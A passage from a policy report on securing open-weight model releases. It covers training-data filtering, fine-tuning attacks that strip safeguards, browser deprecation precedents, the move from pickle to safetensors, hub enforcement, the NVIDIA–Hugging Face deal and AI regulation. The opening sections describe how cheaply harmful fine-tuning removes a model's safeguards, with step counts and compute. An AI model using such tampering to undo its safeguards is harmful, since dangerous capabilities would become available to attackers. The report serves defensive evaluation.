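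The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of text, and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments. The filtered models withstood this over ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. The test did not cover much larger attacks, which a well-funded group could run. This one used text amounting to less than 0.1% of the original training data and took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

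Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models summaries of scientific papers, and the models then answered questions about them well. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.
- It may not work on every model. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers often don't say how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why.
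- It seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests.
- Defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them. Nobody knows yet whether a developer can filter out one without losing the other.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an attacker can find the right paper to give the model, the model may add little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and a model with knowledge of biology may likewise be better at it than a model without. However, they know of no direct test of this in large models.

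O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on deliberately false biology. This didn't help much, and further training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' apparent knowledge.

### Making and testing tamper-resistant models

Developers can also train a finished model to resist later changes. The inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the best methods last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Longer-lasting methods tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

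Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary text unrelated to biological threats. A leading method of suppressing dangerous knowledge after training quickly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data showed no more of that knowledge than before. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could unknowingly weaken the model's safeguards in the same way. Filtering is therefore useful even if a determined attacker can overcome it.

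Testers can find out how long a safeguard lasts by attacking it before release. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with harmful fine-tuning before releasing it. They argue that superficial safeguards can score well on ordinary tests, because a model that refuses everything may still become dangerous after a little retraining.

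Tampering tests have no standard design yet. A safeguard can survive one kind of change and fail against another, and small differences in settings can alter the result. The number of training steps a safeguard withstands is a poor measure of protection by itself. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be harder, but they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. A useful test report would therefore give the time, money and data the attack required, and compare the altered model with others that people can already download.

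If the altered model turns out to be much more dangerous than those, the developer can remove the capability, delay the release or keep the weights closed. The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and pay outsiders to look for flaws while it can still fix every copy.

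## Retiring insecure features, file formats and model versions

Some features are unsafe by design, so no patch can fix them. Browser makers deprecate these features, which means they announce the removal in advance and carry it out in stages. The same method has made model files safer to open, but it works much less well on the models themselves.

### How Chrome removes a feature

Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome* sets out the official procedure. Byers (2017), in *Blink principles of web compatibility*, explains how engineers decide whether a removal would break too much. The steps are roughly these:

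1. Engineers measure how many page visits involve the feature, using statistics from users who share them.
2. They look for a replacement. Chrome generally keeps a feature if websites have no other way to do the same job, though it makes exceptions for security.
3. They announce the plan on a public mailing list, where three senior engineers must approve any significant change.
4. Chrome shows warnings in the tools that web developers use, and Google publishes a timeline.
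5. Chrome turns the feature off by default.
6. Websites that need more time can register for a trial that turns it back on temporarily. Companies sometimes get a setting that does the same on their own machines.
7. Engineers delete the code once websites no longer rely on it.

Deprecation warnings achieve little without a removal date. In *Taking our API deprecation warnings more seriously*, Byers (2015) told colleagues that merely listing a feature as deprecated hardly reduces its use. He changed the procedure so that warnings would include the Chrome version due to remove the feature.

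Chrome's engineers regard 0.1% of page visits as a large share and 0.001% as small but not trivial. They generally consider anything below about 0.00001%, or one visit in 10 million, trivial. These thresholds are low because people view about 771 billion pages a month in Chrome. At that scale, a change that seriously breaks 0.0001% of page views frustrates someone about every three seconds.

Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues (2019) describe a simpler rule of thumb in *Web Feature Deprecation*. A feature qualifies for deprecation if it appears in fewer than 0.03% of page loads, and may still qualify above that if fewer than 0.02% of popular websites use it. The researchers looked for a natural cutoff in the page-load data and found none, so the 0.03% threshold is a judgment about how much disruption is acceptable.

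Chrome tolerates more disruption for security. It stopped websites from sending visitors to one type of address that phishers were abusing, even though 0.05% of all navigations used it. Mirian and colleagues classified 117 deprecations, of which 25 were for security, and argue that such cases could justify more lenient thresholds.

Removing a rarely used feature can also cause serious harm. Chrome once gave no warning period before removing a way of displaying stored files that accounted for 0.0000008% of use. The removal severely disrupted customers who ran Chrome on kiosks, and engineers had to restore the feature for them. Chrome's statistics miss many company networks and users in China, so a feature can look unused when an important group depends on it.

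### Phase-outs that worked

The table compares five attempts to retire something insecure or intrusive.

| Feature | Announced | Outcome | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | July 2017 | Ended in December 2020 | Websites and makers of games and videos |
| SHA-1 certificates | September 2014 | Blocked from January 2017 | Website owners, who needed a new certificate |
| TLS 1.0 and 1.1 | October 2018 | Off by default by mid-2020 | Operators of old servers |
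| Unencrypted connections without a prompt | October 2025 | Prompt on by default in autumn 2026 | The last public websites without encryption |
| Third-party cookies | 2020 | Google kept them | Publishers and the advertising industry |

#### Flash

Flash was Adobe's program for playing videos and games in web pages. On July 25, 2017, Adobe announced that it would stop supporting Flash. *How Apple, Microsoft, Google, and Facebook Plan to Eliminate Flash* (Vanian, 2017) reports that Microsoft and Google had already decided to phase it out because of its many security holes. In *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content*, Adobe gave companies more than three years to move and named the open web standards that could do most of what Flash did.

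Most of the decline came before the announcement. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* reports that the share of desktop Chrome users who visited a site with Flash each day had fallen from 80% to 17% in three years. Chrome had been making Flash less convenient during that time, and it continued afterward. Chromium's *Flash Roadmap* gives the dates:

- In September 2015, Chrome began pausing small, inessential Flash content until the user clicked on it.
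- In October 2016, it began replacing the Flash version of embedded YouTube videos with a modern one.
- During 2017, it started asking permission to run Flash, first on sites the user rarely visited and by October on all of them.
- From September 2018, it forgot that permission whenever the user restarted the browser.
- In July 2019, it turned Flash off by default.
- In January 2021, it removed Flash.

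The YouTube change is worth copying because it required nothing from website owners. Byers notes that no one maintains a substantial part of the web, and that this part will effectively never change. Even active owners can be hard to reach. When a bug in a popular programming library threatened to stop many mobile websites from scrolling, contacting the affected sites had almost no effect. Publishing simple instructions with the library's developers worked much better.

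Adobe also stopped already installed copies of its player from running Flash content, starting January 12, 2021. According to Adobe, companies could list websites where it would still work, at their own risk, or buy support from HARMAN. Fans of old Flash games could still play them, too. Data Horde pointed readers to Ruffle and Flashpoint, two projects that keep Flash content usable.

#### SHA-1 and TLS

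A CA signs a hash of each certificate, and CAs once usually computed that hash with SHA-1. If an attacker can create a harmless certificate and a malicious one with the same hash, the CA's signature on the first also works for the second. Researchers had known since at least 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than intended, and the industry deprecated it in 2011. CAs were still using it in September 2014, when Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) announced that Chrome would start to show websites that relied on it as less secure.

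Chrome retired SHA-1 in stages because disabling an even older algorithm, MD5, had caused problems. Help Net Security's *Google will start gradually sunsetting SHA-1* reports that schools and businesses suddenly had trouble because their network software still used MD5. For SHA-1 certificates valid beyond 2016, Chrome first showed a minor error, then more severe warnings in later versions. It rejected new SHA-1 certificates from January 2016 and planned to reject all of them a year later, the same target as Edge and Firefox, according to Softpedia.

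InfoQ (2016) reported an estimate that up to 61 million websites, about a third of active ones, still used SHA-1 late that year. The most popular sites had mostly moved, and browser makers went ahead with retiring it. A setting in Chrome let companies with private CAs keep using SHA-1 internally for about two more years, and Google (2016) promised to remove the setting in the first version after January 1, 2019. Researchers demonstrated the first practical attack on SHA-1 in February 2017, weeks after Chrome had stopped accepting public certificates that used it.

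In October 2018, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced together that in 2020 they would disable the two oldest versions of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. A newer version had been available for ten years, and about 1% of connections or fewer still used the old ones. The pandemic delayed the change. Mozilla briefly turned the old versions back on in March 2020 so that people could reach government websites with health information, and browser makers finished disabling them that summer.

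### From warning labels to a prompt

If a website uses no encryption, anyone on the network between the website and the visitor can read or change the page. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Chrome that used encrypted connections, or HTTPS, rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then stalled. Chrome began labeling every unencrypted page "Not secure" in 2018.

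*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses of the label. Users often overlook it. It never appears if an unencrypted address immediately forwards the visitor to an encrypted one. It also appears only after Chrome has connected, when an attacker may already have acted. Chrome now asks the user for permission before it connects to an unencrypted address.

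Google spent four years making that prompt tolerable. It offered the setting as an option in 2022, tested it on a small share of users, and turned it on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection. It also contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. That autumn, it turned the setting on by default for everyone else.

The biggest source of needless warnings was private addresses, such as the page for setting up a home router. Chrome doesn't warn about these because they can't easily get a trusted certificate and an attacker would have to be on the same local network. It also doesn't ask again about a site the user visits regularly. As a result, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*).

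Chrome is the first browser to show this prompt by default. It could probably go first because users can click through the prompt or turn it off, so they have little reason to switch browsers. A complete block is riskier for a browser maker acting alone, because users may blame the browser for a broken website and switch to one where the site still works.

### Why third-party cookies survived

A third-party cookie is a small file that lets an advertiser or another outside company recognize the same person on different websites. In 2020, Google said it would remove these cookies from Chrome within about two years. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Google criticized other browsers for simply blocking them and wanted to offer advertisers an alternative first.

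Google dropped FLoC, its first alternative to third-party cookies, in early 2022 after digital rights campaigners objected that it would worsen online discrimination. Its replacement had Chrome share a user's interests with advertisers. Google delayed the removal of third-party cookies first by two years, then to late 2024, then to 2025 (Fortune, 2024). Competition authorities in the UK and the US also examined whether the plan would hurt smaller advertisers, according to Engadget's *Google will keep third-party tracking cookies on Chrome as they are*.

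In July 2024, Google gave up on removing third-party cookies from Chrome and promised a prompt that would let users choose. In April 2025, Google dropped the prompt too, as Chavez (2025) announced in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*. Hunton, a law firm, quotes Google's explanation that publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers had "divergent perspectives".

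Flash and SHA-1 already had working replacements when browser makers set a deadline for retiring them. Google set a deadline for third-party cookies while it was still inventing the replacement. Safari and Firefox were already restricting these cookies, so a lack of support from other browsers doesn't explain why Google's plan failed. The bigger difference was that advertisers and publishers feared losing income, perhaps to Google, which sells advertising itself. Replacing a SHA-1 certificate took a website owner some work but left their business unchanged.

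Google's newest phase-out distributes the burden very differently. From March 2027, Chrome will reject CAs with P-256 keys, which currently account for about a quarter of all unexpired website certificates, a huge share by Chrome's usual standards. But Hurst (2026), who founded Google's own CA, calculates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that it accounts for about two-thirds of the affected certificates. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and other types of key are ready to use. Google also encourages websites to replace their own P-256 keys, though Chrome won't require that for now.

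### How safetensors replaced pickle

Models have their own example of an insecure feature that nearly everyone used. A pickle file can run code on the computer that opens it, so Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022, a format that holds only data. A safetensors file has three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header lists the model's tensors, or blocks of numbers, with the name, number type, shape and position of each.
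3. The numbers follow, one block after another.

A program that opens the file reads the list and copies the numbers into memory. The format leaves out Python objects and instructions, which make pickle both flexible and dangerous. Developers who used pickle to save custom objects with a model have to store them elsewhere. If a model needs its own code, that code goes into a separate file, where a reviewer can at least read it.

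Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the model developer Stability AI hired the security company Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors software. The audit, published in May 2023, found no flaw that would let a file run code, but missing checks allowed someone to build a file that was valid in two formats at once, which could confuse other programs. Hugging Face fixed this. Later that year, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use to run and train models, began saving in safetensors by default.

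Most model makers never had to convert their files themselves. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of safetensors adoptions on Hugging Face came from the company's automatic conversion tool. Like Chrome's treatment of old YouTube videos, automatic conversion also helps users of models whose makers have lost interest. A conversion tool has to open the pickle file first, so it needs the same isolation as a malware scanner.

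Of the repositories in the study, 98.7% kept their old PyTorch files after the conversion to safetensors. This matters less if the software loads the safe file whenever both are present, as Transformers does, but the old files still endanger people whose programs load them. PyTorch's own format, which relies on pickle, remained the most popular in every year from 2019 to 2024, although safetensors was catching up.

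PyTorch's developers then made pickle files safer to load. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused any file that calls a function outside a short list of harmless ones. Users can approve more functions or turn the protection off. The protection had been available since 2022, but users had to know to turn it on. In April 2025, the developers disclosed that an attacker could get around it in versions before 2.6, and Transformers soon stopped loading pickle files with those versions. The study's figures end before these changes, so they are little help in estimating how many people still load pickle files without protection.

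Hugging Face also retired dataset loading scripts, small Python programs that ran on the user's computer to prepare a dataset. Its Datasets library followed the browser procedure closely, warning users from late 2023, requiring explicit permission from mid-2024 and dropping the scripts in July 2025. The replacement was Parquet, a format for storing tables, and Hugging Face converted many datasets automatically. Removing the scripts protected the library's users, but it didn't make all dataset processing safe. The intruder of July 2026 still got into Hugging Face's own systems through a malicious dataset.

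The browser method has already worked in the move to safetensors, at least for new models and up-to-date software. Safetensors files held exactly the same numbers as the originals and usually loaded faster. A few widely used libraries could change the default for most people. Hugging Face paid for much of the conversion, and users had no reason to resist.

Some models still come with Python files that run if the user allows it, and the password-stealing program of November 2026 spread that way. Hugging Face could retire this option too by counting the models that need their own code, building support for the popular ones into its library, and then setting a date after which the library would run such code only in an isolated environment.

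### When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5

Retiring a model is harder because its replacement is a different model. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway published on Hugging Face in October 2022, became the base for many fine-tunes and adapters. In late August 2024, Runway deleted its models from the site without a public explanation, and programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its old address stopped working.

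A copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under another account, with a note that it had no connection to Runway. Hugging Face began using the copy in the documentation examples for its image-generation library. Other people already had the file on their machines or could find it on other sites. Within days, the main effect of the removal was that users got the same model from someone other than its publisher.

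There was a serious argument for retiring Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images. They recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway hasn't said whether this influenced its decision to retire the model. If it did, Runway should have said so, because without an explanation, users and other hubs had no official reason to stop sharing the model.

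The license is weaker than it looks. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely and update the model electronically, and it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the weights have no equivalent of the switch that Adobe built into Flash Player. The license also allows redistribution, so the person who uploaded the copy didn't need Runway's permission.

Users had practical reasons to stay with the old model. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, or one very close to it, so users who moved to a newer image model could lose their whole collection of adapters. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the original weights. Converting a pickle file to safetensors causes neither of these problems.

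### What a developer or hub can still withdraw

A developer can't retire every copy of a model, but it can withdraw some of what makes the model easy to find and use. The table is our own breakdown.

| What to withdraw | What changes | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The hub listing | The model disappears from search results, and new downloads from that page stop | Existing copies and other hubs |
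| The default download | Programs that ask for the model by name get a newer version | Programs that ask for the exact old version |
| Hosted inference, where a company runs the model for customers | The company's customers lose access at once | Copies that people run themselves |
| Support in runtimes | New versions of the program refuse the model or show a warning | Old versions and other programs |
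| Updates | The developer stops fixing the model's settings, code and instructions | The model, which works as before |

Hosted inference is the only one of these that resembles Adobe's switch, because the company running the model can turn it off. Ending updates is the weakest, because weights don't need regular updates to keep working, although an abandoned model may eventually become awkward to run with new software.

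Changing the default download is probably the most useful step for ordinary users. The developer can put corrected weights under the model's general name and keep the old ones available under an exact version number. It should announce the date of the change in advance, because a sudden switch could break adapters or carefully tested products.

Chrome can measure how often pages use an old feature, but a hub can count only downloads, which are a poor measure of use. One company might download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test might download another every hour and never use it. Before setting a retirement date, a hub should therefore ask the makers of popular products and derivatives what they depend on. It could find some of these makers more easily if developers declared which models theirs were derived from.

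A banner on a model's page is as easy to overlook as a browser's "Not secure" label. A runtime could instead ask the user to confirm before it loads a retired version, explain the problem in a sentence, and name the replacement. If the user agrees, the runtime shouldn't ask again for that model unless the reason for the warning changes.

People with a good reason to use the old version need an exemption. A hub could require people to request access to the files for a fixed period, so that researchers can finish their work and companies can test the replacement. This would resemble Chrome's temporary trials, though anyone who downloaded the files could keep them after the period ended.

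When a hub removes a model's files, it should keep the model's page online. The page can give the reason for the removal, the hashes of the withdrawn files, and a link to a replacement, none of which Runway's users got. The hub should also reserve the old name permanently. Otherwise someone else could register it, and every program that still requested the retired model would download whatever that person had uploaded.

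If the files contain malware or illegal material, the hub should remove them immediately, without the usual notice or exemptions.

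## Who could enforce such rules on open-weight models

Enforcement requires someone with the power to remove a model's page, refuse to load a file or reject an unsigned release. Browser makers have similar power over CAs, although no law gave it to them.

### How browser makers gained authority over CAs

In the early 1990s, many experts expected governments to run the web's certificate system. Mueller's *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* describes these plans. The standard format for certificates came from the International Telecommunication Union, an intergovernmental body, and assumed that a national authority would sit at the top of each country's hierarchy. In 1995, Utah passed a law that made a government agency the root certificate authority (CA) and had it license private CAs. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws based on Utah's.

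The web developed differently. Online business crossed borders from the start, and companies that needed secure connections set up their own system instead of waiting for governments to agree on one. Governments run some certificate authorities today, but browser makers decide whether to trust them.

In *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava trace the browser makers' power to their root stores, since a certificate authority that isn't in them can't sell certificates that browsers will trust. There are also so few browser makers that they can easily act together, as they did when they all dropped DigiNotar within days of each other.

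The industry writes its common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, an informal association of CAs and browser makers. Comodo, then one of the larger CAs, called the first meeting in 2005. Cheap domain-validated (DV) certificates, which confirmed only who controlled a domain, were undercutting established CAs, and one participant recalled that the purpose was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". The plan failed. In a sample from January 2023, 61% of certificates came from Let's Encrypt, which issues DV certificates for free. If established model publishers write the rules for newcomers, they may also try to use those rules to limit competition.

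The Forum's first general rules for CAs took effect in 2012, after the DigiNotar breach. A new rule needs the support of a majority of browser makers and two-thirds of the CAs that vote, so CAs can block it. Most votes are close to unanimous. Of 192 ballots over about a decade, 156 passed, and the two groups took opposite sides in only 15.

One of those 15 shows that browser makers have the final say. In September 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that took part voted for the proposal, but only 35% of CAs did, so it failed. In February 2020, Apple announced that it would enforce the limit anyway, and Mozilla and Google followed. When the Forum voted in April 2025 to cut lifetimes to 47 days, no CA voted against it. They may have found the arguments persuasive or realized that they would face the new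 limit either way.

Users are the main check on browser makers, because they can switch browsers if theirs blocks too many websites. Grindal and colleagues point out that this gives browser makers a reason to tighten their rules together, so that users can't switch to a more lenient browser.

### Conflicts of interest and Article 45

Google runs its own CA, which Grindal and colleagues overlook when they argue that browser makers have no stake in the certificate market and so gain nothing by excluding a CA unfairly.

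Google had a bigger conflict of interest in the dispute over third-party cookies, because it sells advertising and removing the cookies from Chrome would have cut off data that rival advertisers used. In February 2022, the UK's competition authority accepted legally binding commitments from Google that gave the authority time to object before the removal. It released Google from the commitments in October 2025, after Google had abandoned the plan.

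A CA has no such protection. Mozilla hears appeals, but its own technical leaders decide them, and no independent body can overrule a root program. Website owners and ordinary users have no vote in the Forum, so they depend on CAs and browser makers to represent them.

The EU has limited browser makers' discretion by law. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognize certain certificates that confirm who owns a website. These come from CAs that European governments approve and supervise. A browser maker may act against such a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificate's integrity, and it must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and lets the certificate keep its status, the browser maker must accept it again.

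Supporters of Article 45 didn't want a few American companies to decide alone whether Europeans could see a website owner's verified identity. In 2023, hundreds of security researchers warned that a government could use an approved CA to intercept web traffic, and that browser makers would no longer be free to remove that CA. Kazakhstan's government had already forced people to install a root certificate that it could use to spy on them.

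According to the preamble of the final regulation, browser makers remain free to protect encryption as they think best. Under one technical standard, a website uses an ordinary certificate for the encrypted connection and a separate, government-approved one to show its owner's identity.

A model hub could face similar demands. If its list of trusted publishers began to affect which models companies buy, a government might require it to list the country's own developers.

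### Comparing five enforcement points

The table compares the organizations that could enforce a rule on open-weight models. The entries are inferences from how each one operates.

| Enforcement point | What it can block | How a user can avoid it | What it gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Listings and downloads on its own site | Use another hub or get a copy from someone else | Fewer infected users and less legal risk, but also fewer uploads |
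| Local runtime | Files it recognizes as harmful | Use an old version or another program | Users' trust if it stops malware, but little if it stops misuse |
| Cloud host | Models on its own servers | Switch hosts or buy the hardware | Less abuse of its service, at the cost of some customers |
| Enterprise buyer | Models on the company's systems | Use a personal device | Fewer security breaches and lawsuits |
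| Base-model developer | The release itself | Choose another developer's model | A better reputation, but possibly fewer users |

**Hubs** benefit from defaults, as browsers do. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian technology company noze, points out that Hugging Face's download library has the site's address built in. A program that asks for a model by name goes to Hugging Face unless someone changes a setting. Most people never will, so a warning or block there would protect them, but someone who wants a banned model has a reason to change the setting.

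**Enterprise buyers** can use the same setting to enforce their own rules. A company can point its programs at an internal copy of the hub that contains only models it has checked. noze recommends that businesses keep local copies of the models they rely on, pin the exact version and verify the files. A company could also require every model to have a signature and a named parent. Publishers who wanted its business would have to comply, much as CAs comply with root programs. These rules would not affect people who use models outside work.

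**Runtimes** are best placed to warn someone who already has a bad file. Several of the most popular ones are open source, though, so anyone can delete a check and share the altered program.

**Cloud hosts** have more influence over large models than small ones. At four bits per parameter, the weights of gpt-oss-120b need about 60 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped hobbyist can afford. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent the hardware. A host that runs the model for its customers can refuse to serve a version without safeguards and monitor how people use the others, while a host that only rents out machines sees much less of what its customers do.

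**Base-model developers** have more control than anyone else until the release and very little afterward.

These organizations could form their own version of the CA/Browser Forum, and they would probably agree on malware quickly. Rules about misuse would be harder, because none of them could impose one the way Apple imposed its limit on certificate lifetimes. CAs had no other way to reach iPhone users, but a model maker who loses access to one hub can move to another, as users of Civitai did when it banned models of real people. Civitai acted partly under pressure from payment processors, so a company outside this list can sometimes influence a hub more than other hubs can.

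### NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay.

TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026), published shortly before the announcement, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Current income can't explain that price. According to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), NVIDIA wants a stronger hold on the software and tools that AI developers use. NVIDIA also benefits from open models in general, because people who run their own models need chips.

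Hugging Face has long depended on looking neutral. Its investors in 2023 included the rival chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, as well as Google and Amazon. It reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA in late 2025.

NVIDIA has made four promises about how it will run the hub:

- It will remain an open platform for the whole AI industry.
- People can keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
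- It will continue to support other companies' chips.
- Nobody will need NVIDIA hardware to build on it or deploy models through it.

Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) found the first three promises in NVIDIA's filing with the US securities regulator. The fourth is not in the filing, but NVIDIA's chief executive, Huang, made it in the announcement on the company's website. Huang resigned in November and returned on December 1, so for a few weeks the person who had made that promise no longer ran the company.

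Critics worry more about gradual favoritism toward NVIDIA's chips than about an outright ban on other companies' chips. Fortune (2026) describes the concern that developers will design models for NVIDIA's chips if that becomes the easiest way to publish them on Hugging Face. According to DW, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he and his co-founders will stay and keep running a neutral platform inside NVIDIA.

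noze suggests checking the promises against how the software behaves. Programs should still be able to download from a mirror, existing tools should continue to work with the hub, and model pages should still accept instructions for any company's chips. These are good tests of openness, but they don't cover security decisions. None of the four promises mentions how the hub will rank models, which warnings it will show or how it will decide what to remove. NVIDIA says that it is the largest contributor of open models to Hugging Face, so it would be making those decisions about its own models and its competitors'.

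The second promise could even hinder enforcement. Taken literally, it would stop the hub from removing a model that steals passwords. NVIDIA presumably means that people can share what they choose within the hub's rules, but saying so would help, because an uploader could otherwise quote the promise when disputing a removal.

#### Where the deal stands

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needed regulators' approval and that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027.

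The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The questions are part of a wider investigation of NVIDIA that began under President Biden. Wallstreetcn reports that the investigation also covers NVIDIA's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. NVIDIA promised to keep that software open too, so regulators can check how well it has kept that promise.

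Yam News reported that, as of October 29, the department had not publicly challenged the Hugging Face deal or announced a "second request", the formal demand for documents that starts an in-depth review.

Regulators have stopped an NVIDIA acquisition before. The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block NVIDIA's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and the company abandoned the deal two months later. noze warns against relying too heavily on this comparison, because NVIDIA's competitors need Arm's designs to make their chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models. In deals like this one, regulators more often ask the buyer to guarantee fair access. They could also require Hugging Face to publish its reasons for removing a model and let an independent body hear appeals. The UK's agreement with Google over cookies is a precedent for supervising a company whose security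 decisions affect its competitors.

### Chinese hubs and developers

Mueller found that the web's certificate system doesn't follow national borders, even in China. Model distribution already follows them to some extent. Since 2023, developers in mainland China have needed a workaround to reach Hugging Face, but they can use Alibaba's ModelScope. A ban imposed by Hugging Face therefore doesn't directly affect ModelScope's users. Alibaba also makes Qwen and hosts Qwen's competitors on ModelScope, which gives it the conflict of interest that critics fear at NVIDIA.

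Western hubs have some influence over Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen has more derivatives on Hugging Face than any other model family, and a developer that wants users abroad has a reason to stay there. Hugging Face could require Alibaba to sign its releases and document them properly. It would have much less success asking Alibaba to withhold a model, because Alibaba could publish it on ModelScope, and anyone could then copy it elsewhere.

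China's rules focus on companies that offer AI to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services available to people in China and exclude internal research and development. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee tells companies to build such services only on base models registered with the authorities. Regulators therefore enforce the rules through service providers. This works for a chatbot with millions of users, but someone who runs a derivative model at home doesn't need to register anything.

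### Legal duties on people who modify models

#### European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a person who modifies a model can become one of those developers. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold based on computing power:

*computing power used for the modification* > ⅓ × *computing power used to train the original*

Suppose a developer trained a base model with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Someone who retrained it with more than 10²⁴ calculations would count as the provider of a new model and would have to document the changes and any new training data. Someone who used fewer would have none of these duties.

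Almost no fine-tune comes close to the threshold. The tampering test by O'Brien and colleagues used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the test used less than 1/300 of the threshold amount. Merging and quantizing usually involve no training.

The threshold exempts hobbyists from paperwork, which seems right, but it also exempts almost everyone who removes a model's safeguards, because computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

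Most of the AI Act's duties therefore fall on the base model's developer. Developers who release a model under a genuinely open license are exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall can stop the developer from distributing an open-weight model, but it can't remove the copies on other people's machines.

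Hubs come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. A hub that learns of illegal content and leaves it online can become liable for it. When a hub removes something, it generally has to tell the uploader why, and larger platforms must also offer a way to appeal. An uploader in the EU therefore has procedural rights that a CA facing removal from a root store doesn't have.

#### United States

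Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. In July 2024, an agency of the Commerce Department reviewed the risks of open weights and advised the government to monitor those risks but not restrict releases for the time being. That advice predates open-weight models as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. Another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested open-weight models such as DeepSeek's after their release. The center can warn buyers about what it finds, but by then anyone can already download the model.

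California has considered two different ways to treat derivatives. The first was SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a catastrophe. A fine-tuner would have taken over that responsibility only after spending more than $10 million. Developers of open models objected that they would be held responsible for changes they couldn't control.

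The second, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It applies only to developers who themselves use more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a few chips uses far fewer.

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 imposes any duties on a typical person who removes a model's safeguards. SB 1047 would have made the base model's developer responsible, which might have led developers to run more tampering tests before release or to release fewer open models.

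#### Licenses and model cards

A developer can set its own conditions in the license. Meta's Llama license bans certain uses and requires anyone who breaks its terms to delete the model. Meta would have to find the violator and go to court to enforce this, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. A license works better against a company with assets and a reputation than against an anonymous uploader. Many popular models have Apache 2.0 or MIT licenses, which don't restrict what people use the models for.

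A developer can ask a model hub to remove derivatives that break the developer's license, which is faster than suing every user. Derivatives often carry a different license from their parent model, so the hub would need a reliable record of lineage to know which terms apply.

Model cards are mostly voluntary, but what they say may still have legal consequences. If a company falsely claims in a model card that it tested the model for a particular danger, a consumer protection agency could treat the claim as deceptive. That risk gives cautious companies a reason to disclose less. A hub could counter this by requiring specific fields, including one for "not tested".

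### Should governments review open weights before release?

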